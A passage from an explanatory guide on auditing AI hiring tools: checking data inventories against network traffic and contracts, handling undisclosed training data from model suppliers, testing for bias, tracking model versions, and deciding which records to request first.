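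Everything in the file should also appear in the inventory. If a tool supposedly scores only words, a field called "engagement" in its record needs an explanation.

With the employer's permission, the auditor can apply as a test candidate and record all the network traffic the browser or app sends. Tools built into browsers list each request, its destination, its size and often its contents. The auditor might find that video from the camera starts uploading before the applicant presses "record", or that mouse movements go to an analytics company missing from the list of recipients.

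This method covers only data sent from the applicant's device. If the vendor's server later forwards the recording to a transcription company, that transfer won't appear in the applicant's browser. To trace such transfers, the auditor needs the server's logs of outgoing requests and the vendor's contracts and bills. For example, a bill from a facial-analysis company would be evidence against a claim that the tool never analyzes faces.

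The auditor should check that every data type, purpose, recipient and retention period in the inventory matches the privacy notice and the contract. The ICO found that a games vendor's contracts didn't mention its reuse of candidates' data to develop its tool and other products. To check retention, the auditor can ask for the oldest recording in storage. If it is older than the retention limit, deletion isn't working. The auditor should measure its age from the date of collection, because a vendor can restart the retention period each time it updates a record.

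**The auditor should interview people separately.** A developer may explain that the score is only one piece of evidence, while a hiring manager says she sorts applicants by score and reads the first 50. Both may be accurately describing the tool as they know it. The inventory should record the manager's practice as an unofficial threshold, since anyone ranked below 50th is effectively rejected.

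Galdon Clavell also recommends "adversarial" audits to check whether a vendor's information is complete and accurate. The auditor gathers evidence without relying on the vendor, for example by interviewing applicants, collecting data from volunteers or submitting invented profiles. Invented profiles work best when the employer agrees to them and removes them afterwards, so they don't take places from real applicants.

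### When a supplier won't disclose its training data

The hotel tool sends transcripts to another company's language model, and that company may refuse to say what it trained the model on. If so, the vendor should enter "undisclosed" in the inventory, with the supplier's name, the model's version, the question the vendor asked and the date of the refusal. An entry such as "publicly available data" would hide the fact that the vendor doesn't know.

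Some information about the model is usually available. Punzi and colleagues explain that the model's developer must publish a summary of its training content, in addition to the limited documentation that the vendor receives under the AI Act. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also fill in a standard form about the model, but it largely follows the Act's limited requirements, so it doesn't give vendors much more information.

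The auditor should ask separately what data the supplier trained the model on and whether the supplier will keep applicants' transcripts or train future models on them. The vendor may never learn the answer to the first question, but it can settle the second in a contract, and applicants have more at stake in it. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. The AI Act encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend standard terms for such agreements. Punzi and colleagues report that the office has not yet published any, but sample clauses from other bodies exist.

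Testing can make up for part of the missing information. The auditor can give the model the same answer with different names or dialects, remove one detail at a time to see what changes the score, and run each test repeatedly. Such tests can find a bias without explaining where it came from. The examples should be new and unpublished, since the model may have been trained on public tests.

An audit's results apply only to the model version the auditor tested. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the vendor should keep a fixed set of interviews, rescore them every day or week, and investigate any change in the scores. It should also log which version produced each applicant's score.

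Switching to a model that the vendor can run on its own computers would prevent unannounced changes and allow closer inspection. It might not reveal the training data, because many developers release models without it. If the vendor can get neither disclosure nor a stable version, and its own tests are inconclusive, the employer shouldn't use the model's score to reject anyone.

### What to request first

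An auditor with a week can't work through 488 questions. Before anything else, they should ask the vendor and employer to stop deleting the logs from the period under audit, as far as the law allows. A training dataset will probably still exist next month, but last spring's error logs may not. The remaining requests can follow in this order:

1. A list of every data type, with its purpose, recipients and retention period. It is short, and it may reveal something the employer has to stop at once, such as inferring emotions from faces in the EU.
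2. The number of people at each stage, by group, from the first invitation to the final decision, with failures and withdrawals.
3. The labels, and any evidence that links scores to performance at work.
4. The pass marks and model versions, with the dates of changes.
5. Ten or twenty complete applicant files, which the auditor chooses.
6. Datasheets for the training and testing data, beginning with the part of the tool that rejects the most people.

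The first two requests come early because they take little effort and can change what the auditor does next. If the chatbot rejects 70% of applicants and the interview only 5%, the auditor should spend more time on the chatbot, even if the interview's language model is more interesting.

Galdon Clavell has a different short list for inspectors who can't examine every possible source of bias: defining the groups at risk, testing the system's output, examining the training data and applying measures of fairness. This list suits a bias audit of a tool that nearly always returns a score. But an inspector who tested only the hotel tool's finished scores would calculate a ratio of 0.90 and miss the failed recordings.

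### Whether inventories turn into paperwork

Sloane and colleagues warn that weak audit requirements could become a "bureaucratic shield" for unscrupulous companies, and a long inventory could become one too. The ICO found, for example, that the games vendor had privacy risk assessments but had not reviewed them since 2019. The vendor had marked several questions "N/A" or left them unfinished, and the relevant staff were not fully aware of the safeguards that should have been in place. Other vendors had completed their assessments just before the ICO arrived.

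Gebru and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they tested their questions on product teams at two large technology companies. They reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and moved the legal and ethical ones out of a separate section, because teams were more likely to answer them alongside questions about collecting or labeling the data. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with questions of fact. Asking what the consent form said, instead of whether the team complied with the law on consent, means the team has to refer to the form rather than just say yes.

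"Datasheets for Datasets" also insists that people, not software, should write datasheets, so that a dataset's creators have to think about it. The case is less clear for an auditor, because software can count failed recordings every day and more reliably than a person filling in a form. But someone who took part in the decision should explain why the vendor chose a label or removed 310 recordings.

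*AI Data Development* (2025) includes a scoring scheme for datasheets that gives 1 point for a clear statement of a dataset's purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. An auditor could use it to compare vendors quickly, but the scores are of limited use because a clear statement earns a point even if it is false. Each important answer therefore needs supporting evidence. In Galdon Clavell's checklist, the inspector records a link to each document that exists and a justification for each one that doesn't.

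It is still unknown whether all this improves hiring. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated their toolkit with users, and list such studies as future work. A tool can be useless even if the inventory of its data is perfect, so the matrix has separate headings for the tool's function and assumptions.

The paperwork objection applies much more strongly to long questionnaires that nobody checks than to an inventory in which the auditor can recalculate the totals, open the files and find the oldest recording. A small employer could start with the first two requests on the list above and repeat them whenever the vendor changes a model, a supplier or the interview questions.
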